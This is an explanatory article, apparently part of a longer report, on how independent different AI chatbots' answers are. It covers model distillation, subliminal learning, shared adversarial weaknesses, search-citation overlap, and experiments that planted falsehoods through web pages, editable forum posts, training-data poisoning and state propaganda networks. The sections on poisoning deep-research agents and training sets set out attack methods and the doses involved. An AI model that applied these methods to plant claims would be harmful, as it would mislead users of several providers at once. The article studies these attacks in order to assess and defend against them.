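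Chinese officials rejected the accusation. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance, and that four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The state-run Global Times, which published their article, complained that the agencies had given no evidence. The commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

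Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had come out at the start of the year. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had also questioned the evidence for an earlier American claim about that model. The companies may still have distilled American models, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which company copied which model.

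People with inside knowledge also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Whether the copying broke any rules doesn't affect how independent the providers are. If each government is right about the other country's companies, models in the two countries have been learning from each other, and a user who checks an American chatbot against a Chinese one is getting a less independent second opinion than it seems.

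How many of the teacher's errors a student model inherits depends on what it copies. Most of the skills on the agencies' list are ones such as coding, reasoning and legal writing, and a student that learns to program from Claude needn't pick up Claude's mistakes about sweeteners. It would pick them up if its developers collected Claude's answers about food safety. A falsehood that enters the teacher after the copying won't reach the student that way.

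### Can a student inherit what the teacher never states?

A student model may also pick up its teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them, which Alex Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and filtered out any explicit reference to the animal. A student trained on the lists developed the same preference.

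In the experiments that *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recounts, subliminal learning worked when the teacher and student started as the same model, but not when they came from different base models. With a shared starting point, training pushes the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had already moved. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between an OLMo model and a Qwen model in either direction. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, the Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before.

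More recent work shows that the barrier is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models, mostly from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a trial as a success if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did, where the comparison students' teachers had no such preference.

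| Teacher and student | Successful trials | Typical increase when successful (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The preference crossed between model families, but far more weakly than within one model. A teacher with a preference uses some numbers more often than others, and these frequencies carried part of the signal. In Pythia models, random lists with the same number frequencies still produced 40–92% of the effect.

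Tang and colleagues got more consistent results when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of its finished text. A preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A company copying a rival through its public service normally can't see all those probabilities, but anyone can compute them for a model with published weights. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose, which is closer to what companies copy.

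These results concern small models and narrow traits, such as a favourite animal or colour. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed commercial models and copying between different models to future work. For now, there is much better evidence that errors spread from one company's model to another's through false statements in copied answers than through hidden signals in unrelated text.

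### Shared weaknesses after copying

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether learning from the same teacher gives different models the same weaknesses. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to defeat a set share of the models, divided by the number of models. For a group of eight models, the score is 1/8 if one attack defeats them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

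One study compared the same models before and after training on a shared teacher's outputs, first DeepSeek-R1's and then Claude Opus 4.6's. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to defeat every model.

| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five providers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

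For the eight models, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.51 after training on the first teacher. Because the models were otherwise the same, this is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of finished products. The drop seems to be only partly due to each model becoming easier to defeat on its own. In a third group, of ten small models, the score for defeating 85% of them fell by 15%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5%.

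The more varied group kept more of its protection after both rounds of training, scoring 0.48 compared with 0.29 for the group made up almost entirely of Qwen models, although the groups differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The attacks aimed to get harmful responses rather than false ones, so the numbers don't carry over to planted falsehoods. Still, the results show that models from different companies can become easier to defeat together without anyone intending it.

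### When models train on one another's output

Companies can copy one another unintentionally, because people publish chatbot answers on the web and later models train on them. Hodel and West simulated this loop on a small scale. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its own part. Each model then wrote new text, and the researchers pooled this text, divided it equally among the models, and retrained them on it. They ran this cycle for ten rounds.

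After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on. The single model did best at first, then quickly got worse. The group of sixteen started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best in both families of model they tried.

More variety helped only up to a point because the models were sharing a fixed amount of text. With sixteen models, each began with a sixteenth of the text and had learned little by the end of the first round. A single model learned a lot at first but then trained only on its own output, which repeated its mistakes and could not restore anything it had lost. In a group, each model received some new information because the others had trained on different articles. Once the quality of the text had fallen, training each model on a smaller share of it also did less damage.

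The best number of models depended on the experiment's settings, so four is not a recommended number of AI companies. The best number rose with the number of rounds, because the early disadvantage of splitting the text mattered less over a longer period, and it also rose with the size of the model. When Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, sixteen did best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but barely changed the best number.

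The experiment measured how well models predict text, not whether their answers are true, and it scored each model separately instead of combining their answers. It also doesn't show what would happen to a falsehood. If one of the sixteen models began repeating a planted claim, its writing would make up a sixteenth of the next round's text, and the researchers' shuffling would give some of it to every other model. The exchange that kept the models from decaying could also spread the claim to providers that had first resisted it.

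## Do AI search tools draw on different sources?

Two models that learned the same errors in training can still give different answers if they look up different pages. AI search tools mostly cite different pages for the same question, so a single planted page will often reach the users of only one tool. But tools that cite different pages may be searching the same index, and different pages may all repeat one original source.

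### From question to citation

An AI search tool may answer from memory instead of searching the web. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared ordinary Google results with five AI search systems. One of them, a version of GPT-4o that could choose when to search, typically cited no pages, while AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, typically cited nine. When asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, this GPT-4o never searched and got them all right. But when asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, it answered that he was alive. Because a tool that answers from memory doesn't read new pages, it misses recent news as well as any pages recently planted to manipulate its answers.

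A tool that does search usually rewrites the question first. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query to another search company. Tools differ in how much their queries vary. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, repeating each one 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States, which gave 400 sets of repeats per tool. Perplexity used the same search query throughout a set in 298 cases, and ChatGPT did so in only two.

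The query then goes to an index, a stored copy of web pages that software can search quickly. A tool can't find a page that is missing from every index it uses. Ranking software orders the matching pages, the system passes some of them to the model, and the answer cites some of those.

AI search tools favour different kinds of source. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 94% of the links Claude and ChatGPT gave for questions about consumer electronics went to independent sites such as reviewers and news outlets. For Perplexity, 53% went to independent sites, 32% to manufacturers and shops, and 15% to social media, mainly YouTube. Perplexity would presumably be more likely than the other two to cite a fake video review.

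Publishers also influence what a tool can cite. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, *The New York Times* and Reuters. All 21 use a setting to opt their pages out of Gemini. The setting doesn't apply to AI Overviews, which could still cite them.

### Which indexes do the tools search?

Gemini and AI Overviews search Google's index, and Microsoft's Copilot searches Microsoft's. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* names ChatGPT, a competitor, as a customer of its retrieval system and says that the system already powers "most of the world's major AI assistants", a marketing claim that is hard to check. Microsoft now sells the same technology to other developers under the name Web IQ, which it launched on June 2, according to PPC Land (2026). Search Engine Land reports that Web IQ runs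 on the index behind Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may send queries to Bing when people use it through a company or university account, but Bing is only one of its suppliers. Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index* relies partly on labels that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers between May and July 2026. The labels separated results in OpenAI's own index from those that other companies had scraped from search engines. Rudzki counts at least eight outside suppliers. A colleague also asked ChatGPT about a website that normally had no visitors from search, and Google recorded a jump in activity for the site on the days of the test. This evidence is indirect, and Rudzki's employer, Peec AI, sells software for tracking brands in AI answers.

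OpenAI's move towards its own index is better documented. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in Google's antitrust trial that the company had started building one in 2023 and aimed to use it to answer 80% of queries. According to Rudzki, Turley also said it would take at least five years to find out whether OpenAI could use it for all queries.

Brave, which makes a web browser, has its own search index. Huang lists Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere among Brave's customers in *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search*, but the article seems to date from late 2024 and the arrangements may have changed. *The engines that cite the web* reports that Anthropic runs a crawler for a search index, but that doesn't show whether Claude also uses results from other companies.

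Outsiders don't know what share of each tool's searches goes to which index. They know that ChatGPT and Copilot can both find a page in Bing's index, but they can't work out how many people that page could reach. Whether either tool would cite it depends on the query, how the results are ranked and which ones the tool selects.

### How much do the citations overlap?

Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pages that appear on both lists by the number of different pages across the two lists. If two tools each cite ten pages and have three in common, they cite 17 different pages in total, so the overlap is 3/17, or about 0.18. The index ranges from 0 for lists with no pages in common to 1 for identical lists.

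Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries on Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini in December 2025, and compared the sources for the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources. The overlap averaged 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. The lists were similar in length, so differences in length don't explain the low overlap.

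All three products belong to Google and search Google's index, so a low overlap between two tools does not indicate that they use separate indexes. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) asked for 1,000 product rankings and compared the websites each tool cited with those in Google's top ten results. Although Gemini searches Google, its overlap with Google's results was 0.11, slightly lower than Claude's 0.13 and Perplexity's 0.15. GPT-4o's was 0.04.

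In *Generative Engine Optimization*, the same team compared tools from three companies directly, using questions about cars and consumer electronics:

| Pair of tools | Cars | Consumer electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Perplexity | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude and ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | 0.10 | 0.09 |

These figures compare all the websites that each tool cited on a topic, so they don't measure the overlap on a typical question. A site counts as shared even if the two tools cited it for different questions, which raises the score. But a site that both tools cited every time counts only once, which lowers it.

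Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, chose subjects closer to collective knowledge. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and the four tools together cited 26,266 different pages. The tools' separate totals add up to 27,264, only 998 more, so at most 998 pages, or 4%, appeared in more than one tool's answers. The tools overlapped more in the websites they cited. By the same arithmetic, between 16% and 48% of the 7,675 sites appeared in more than one tool's answers.

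Their citations were also concentrated. Allaham and Diakopoulos found a Gini index of 0.68, on a scale where 0 means every site receives the same number of citations and values near 1 mean a single site receives nearly all of them. The 25 most cited sites received 24% of all citations, while 59% of sites were cited only once. Concentration is not necessarily a weakness, since government websites received a third of the citations to those top 25. It is more worrying when many searches return a site that anyone can edit.

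*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the lowest overlap, based on 15 prompts given to four tools on the same day in June. Overlap between pairs of tools averaged 0.008, and 85% of the comparisons had no page in common. Tannenbaum founded a company that sells software for improving a brand's visibility in AI search, all 15 prompts were about that kind of software, and the full data are not public. The study is weak evidence about overlap between tools on health or politics.

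If at least 96% of cited pages appear in only one tool's answers, as the audits suggest, a falsehood on an ordinary page will usually reach only some users. But a manipulator may target a page that several tools cite, or use many pages.

### Would the same tool cite the same pages twice?

Some of the difference between tools is just the variation that anyone would see by asking one tool twice. Three studies measured both:

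| Study | What the score compares | Two different tools | One tool, asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Pages | 0.11–0.18 | 0.46–0.78 |
| Tannenbaum | Pages | 0.008 | 0.33 (a day apart) |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Items listed in the answer, in order | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The rows use different measures, so values can be compared only within a row. In every row, switching tools changes the results more than asking the same tool again. The gap is smaller for answers than for pages, which is a first sign that different sources don't always lead to different answers.

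Asking a tool the same question again can change many of the websites it draws on. *Ask Again* found that the overlap in websites between two runs was 0.85 for Perplexity, 0.54 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found lower overlaps but the same order, with about 0.50 for Perplexity, 0.40 for ChatGPT's search and 0.30 for Gemini. Perplexity may be the most stable partly because it sends the same query each time.

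The sources that AI search tools cite also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, the overlap between old and new sources was only 0.18 for AI Overviews, compared with 0.45 for ordinary Google results. Sources also differ between versions of the same product. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compared the websites that Chinese tools cited in a browser with those they cited in the same company's phone app. The overlap was 0.55 for Doubao, 0.51 for DeepSeek and only 0.19 for Alibaba's Qwen, so two people using Qwen, one in a browser and one in the app, may read answers based on largely different sites.

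This variation makes disagreement a less useful warning. Kirsten and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and repeated them five minutes later. The answer changed for 9% to 27% of the questions, depending on the system, even with the randomness in the models' wording set as low as each system allowed. AI Overviews first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then that it does. Someone who gets different answers from two chatbots should ask each again before concluding that the companies' sources differ.

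A few disagreements between tools are stable across repeated runs, though such cases are rare. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer, while Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports every time. Switching tools changed answers least on questions whose answers barely varied from run to run, and more than twice as much on the most open-ended questions. Variety among tools may therefore be greatest for recommendations and other matters of opinion, where there is often no false claim to detect.

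### Do different pages mean independent evidence?

Different pages can have the same content. Kirsten and colleagues found that the AI systems covered about as many of the main ideas on a subject as ordinary search did, despite citing different pages. When AI Overviews' citations changed over two months, the range of ideas in the summaries stayed much the same. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues asked four tools to name a brand, such as the best-known camera brand, and any two gave the same name 71–81% of the time. Some of this agreement comes from shared training data, and some comes from the tools giving the right answer.

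Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested the connection more directly by comparing repeated answers to the same prompt. Answers that shared more websites were only slightly more alike, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.11. Replacing a tool's sources evidently has little effect on what it recommends.

One reason is that many newspapers reprint stories from agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press. OpenAI named both agencies among its publishing partners when it launched ChatGPT's search, while Gemini cited no Reuters pages in Grossman's audit. If ChatGPT cites a story on Reuters' own site and Gemini cites a local newspaper that reprinted it, their overlap is zero even though both rely on the same reporter's work.

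Automated writing makes it easier to repeat existing material. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of the cited pages through detection software, which classified about 16% of the pages it could read as AI-generated. The share was 28% among pages cited by Copilot and 7% among those cited by ChatGPT. These pages may be accurate, and some may report something new. But if a program has reworded an existing article, comparing web addresses or exact wording won't identify the new page as a copy.

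Counting citations can also exaggerate the support for a claim within a single answer. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won. AI Overviews named Paul the winner and cited several sources. Only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim.

To see how far page counts can mislead, suppose the food company from the sweetener example issues a press release claiming that regulators have found its rival's product damages the kidneys. A news agency writes a story based on the release. Someone then asks four AI search tools about the sweetener, and each cites two pages:

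| Tool | First page | Second page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national newspaper that reprints the agency's story | A local newspaper that reprints the same story |
| 2 | A trade magazine that rewrites the press release | A health blog that summarises the magazine |
| 3 | An online encyclopedia that cites the national newspaper | A forum post that links to the health blog |
| 4 | The press release on the company's own site | An AI-written buying guide based on the health blog |

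No two tools share a page or even a website, so every audit described above would give an overlap of zero. But all eight pages get the claim from the press release. If releases like this are false 20% of the time and nobody checks them, there is a 20% chance that all eight pages are wrong. If each page were based on an independent investigation with the same 20% chance of error, all eight would be wrong about once in 390,000 cases (0.2⁸).

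A copier can add evidence by checking the claim before repeating it. Suppose the agency's reporter calls the regulator before publishing, and the call exposes three out of four false releases. Of every 100 releases, the agency would then publish all 80 true ones and 5 of the 20 false ones, so about 6% of its published stories would be false, down from 20%. But the two newspapers that reprint the story rely on that same call, so the figure would stay at 6% even with a hundred more reprints.

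High overlap can mislead too. If all four tools had cited only the regulator's list of rulings, which contains nothing about the sweetener, their overlap would have been 1 and all four could have given the right answer. Judging how independent several answers are requires tracing each claim back to the people who first established it and finding out who checked it along the way. Tannenbaum suggests that future audits group pages with matching content, which would catch the reprinted agency story but probably not the encyclopedia entry or the buying guide, which make the same claim in their own words.

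## How many providers repeat a planted falsehood?

If AI search tools mostly cite different pages, a single planted page should mislead the users of only some of them. People have tested this by publishing invented facts and asking several chatbots about them. Others have asked chatbots about falsehoods that governments were already spreading.

### A hot-dog contest and an invented disease

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which tech journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He made up a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Google's Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim less than a day later, but Claude was not. Three of the four products, made by two of the three companies,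 therefore repeated the falsehood.

Despite Schneier's title, the claim almost certainly came through retrieval, because companies don't train and release new models overnight. Gemini and AI Overviews search the same index, so their failing together isn't surprising. Germain's account doesn't explain why Claude got it right. Claude may never have retrieved the article, like chatbot C in the sweetener example, or it may have retrieved the article and not relied on it, like chatbot D. If Claude never retrieved it, its users were protected only until the article turned up in its search results.

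The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they seemed to take the article more seriously for a while, though a careful human reader would have given that line no weight.

An imitation of Germain's test was less successful. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article ranking herself first in a later contest, but either Google's tool or ChatGPT (he couldn't remember which) still named him as champion. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Publicity also helped to correct the claim. After the story came out, a reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok about the contest, and Grok described Germain's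 article as a deliberate fake, though this doesn't show how Grok would have answered on the first day.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a more serious falsehood in early 2024. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review) about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented. The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up.

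By April 2024, three chatbots were treating an invented disease, bixonimania, as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it relatively rare, Gemini blamed it on blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, names chatbots from these three companies and none that rejected the disease. Copilot relied on OpenAI's models, so its answer is less independent of ChatGPT's than Gemini's is.

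In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she intended the falsehood to enter training data through Common Crawl. The chatbots repeated the claim within a few months, and a new model usually takes longer to build, which suggests that at least some of the first answers came from retrieval. Models trained later could have learned the claim from the same pages. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much retrieval and training each contributed.

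When she described only symptoms, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies, and would name bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens. So fewer patients would have seen the false diagnosis than the answers to direct questions suggest.

But some scientists were also fooled. A peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. A patient who compared three chatbots and then looked for a journal article would have found four sources that agreed, all based on one team's hoax.

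### One edited page and many research reports

A deep-research agent is an AI product that breaks a question into many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. They found that on many subjects the searches keep returning the same few pages that anyone can add text to, such as Reddit threads. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Running many searches therefore may not dilute the effect of any one page.

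Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack without changing the real web. They intercepted the agent's search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the entry for one frequently retrieved page. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent received the planted words, and how often its report then mentioned the product or business.

| Agent | Received the planted words | Mentioned the invention, if received | Mentioned it, all runs |
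|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

How often the agents repeated the planted text depended heavily on the topic. When the text reached them, they recommended a non-existent roadside-assistance service in 45–100% of reports, but an unknown cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. Questions about weight-loss supplements rarely led to the same editable page, so there was almost nothing to attack. Zhang and colleagues chose topics where community sites were likely to appear and manipulation could be profitable, so the averages overstate the risk for ordinary questions. The simulation also assumed that no moderator would delete the planted text.

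All three agents used Google's search results and the same OpenAI model, so this is not a comparison of providers. Even so, the editable pages they kept retrieving overlapped fairly little, with a Jaccard index between 0.13 and 0.20 for each pair of agents. One edited page could therefore reach many reports by a single agent and some reports by the others.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial system, because they could not intercept those companies' searches and considered it unethical to plant false text on the live web. They did count the pages that OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products cited for the same 176 questions. Editable community sites supplied 12.1% of Gemini's 5,157 citations but only 3 of OpenAI's 748. A planted comment would probably show up more often in Gemini's reports than in OpenAI's, though a system can use a page without citing it.

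After an early version of the study became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements said that people were already trying this on their forums. Zhang and colleagues responded by using Co-STORM to simulate an attack on 460 questions adapted from such forums. Ten percent of the agent's reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

Checking a second source may not expose this kind of manipulation. The altered reports closely resembled the clean reports on the same questions, except that they included one extra recommendation. If one chatbot suggests six restaurants and another suggests five of the same six, few people would suspect that the sixth doesn't exist. Checking works better for false claims that another source would have to contradict, such as a claim that regulators have found that a sweetener damages the kidneys.

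### Planted text in training data

A falsehood in a model's training data can affect answers even when the chatbot doesn't search the web. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would become impractical as training sets grew. But Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough, regardless of model size.

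Those documents created a backdoor, which made the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. A backdoor is an imperfect model of a false belief because the rest of the training data contains little or nothing about an unusual trigger, whereas a false claim about a well-known sweetener is contradicted by every accurate page on the subject. About 250 documents may be enough for a subject that almost nobody has written about, but a familiar one would probably take many more.

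Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text could get into a training set through the comment sections of ordinary websites. About 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined had comments. When they simulated planted comments on those pages, text-extraction software kept 72% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all crawled pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

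At that rate, someone would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate is uncertain because they used one developer's filters, took Common Crawl as a stand-in for the companies' own crawlers, and posted nothing on real websites, some of which would have blocked automated comments.

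They also trained small models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the lowest dose raised how often the model preferred the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, using data that contained no planted text, the increase shrank to 2.3 percentage points. With a dose a hundred times higher, it shrank from 19 points to 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

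Even the lowest dose was far larger than 250 short comments. A model of that size trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of them, or 520,000 tokens, came from planted text. This equals about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. Getting a model to repeat a falsehood about a well-known company therefore seems to be a very different task from creating a backdoor, and a harder one.

Neither study tested whether the same planted text would affect several companies' models. Differences in the companies' filters would not necessarily prevent this. If five companies each kept a different 0.13% of the same crawled pages, comments planted on 190,000 of those pages would put a different set of about 250 planted documents into each company's training set. A company would avoid the attack only if its filters removed nearly all comments, for instance by deleting comment sections before training.

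There is better evidence that state media have affected commercial models through training. In an experiment described by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, researchers further trained an open-weight model on news scripted by the Chinese state. The model became more likely to answer favourably about China's leaders and institutions, and scripted news had a larger effect than other state media. Consistent with this, commercial models were more favourable towards China when asked in Chinese than in English. For OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, human raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government about 75% of the time.

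This influence can reach several companies' models at once without anyone breaking into them or targeting them, because state outlets publish large amounts of free text. But the tests measured how favourable the answers were, and an answer can be favourable without containing a falsehood. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the models in the original study did. A model that can complete a slogan won't necessarily present it as true, but the finding suggests that developers have not filtered this material out.

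### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites, launched in April 2022, that republishes material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It produces no original reporting, according to Meduza (2025). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argues that the network is meant more to get into chatbots' search results and training data than to persuade human readers. Targeting chatbots in this way is known as LLM grooming.

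In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It concluded that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*. But a chatbot can cite a page without repeating its false claim. The Daily Declaration (2025) describes one that correctly denied that Donald Trump had ordered the closure of a military facility in Greece, but cited three Pravda articles that said he had.

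Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules. They also objected that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test in Manchester and Bern, putting 13 questions to four chatbots four times in each city. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard.

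Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The published percentages make it possible to work out how the 21 were divided among the chatbots:

| Chatbot (104 answers each) | Supported a false claim | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 | 0 |
| Copilot | 2 | 28 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 6 |

Gemini was wrong most often, though it never cited Pravda. Its errors may have come from other web pages, training or guesswork. Copilot cited Pravda most but was rarely wrong, so an audit that counted only citations would have ranked Gemini as more reliable than Copilot.

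Alyukov and colleagues used Copilot in a mode based on the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT-4o, yet one of the two cited Pravda in more than a quarter of its answers and the other never did. Because the model was the same, the difference must come mainly from what each company added to it, such as its search system and instructions. Siri and Gemini could differ in the same way.

Citations of the Pravda network were also confined to five of the 13 questions, and on each of those only one of the four chatbots cited it. Copilot did so on four, and Grok on the fifth, which was about Ukrainian fighters supposedly burning an effigy of Trump. But about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim presented the claim as one side of conflicting reports. Such an answer doesn't count as a failure, but it could still leave a reader thinking that an invented story is open to debate.

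Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. All 34 Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, and none came in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, the citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

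Their results are a good reason to doubt that the network had changed how the models generally described the war. They are weaker evidence against manipulation, because a manipulator can create a data void by inventing a subject, as Germain did with his hot-dog championship. Lawfare describes Russian stories about Ukrainian corruption that mentioned particular luxury properties, such as a hotel and casino in Cyprus. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about these stories, several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. A reliable newspaper is unlikely to have written about a purchase that never took place, so a search for the details will mostly return pages by the people who made them up.

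### Later tests of state propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a newer test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

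When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse on a story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. The story came from a video forged to look like the work of the French magazine *Le Point*. Meta AI attributed it to the magazine, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

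NPR applied a strict standard, counting partly correct answers as failures. Google objected that many of these answers gave useful context and links, and that few people ask questions like NPR's. NPR also tested ordinary search, counting a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots had a lower failure rate than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries shown above those results had the highest. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered.

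The sources a chatbot found seem to have had some effect on its accuracy. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his work had found AI tools less accurate when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Reliable sources on a fabricated event are scarce for every provider, so this weakness could affect several of them at once.

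Some companies corrected their products after NPR contacted them. Google had already updated some answers, and Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft. So repeating the same 30 questions would be a poor test of whether the products had become more resistant to new stories.

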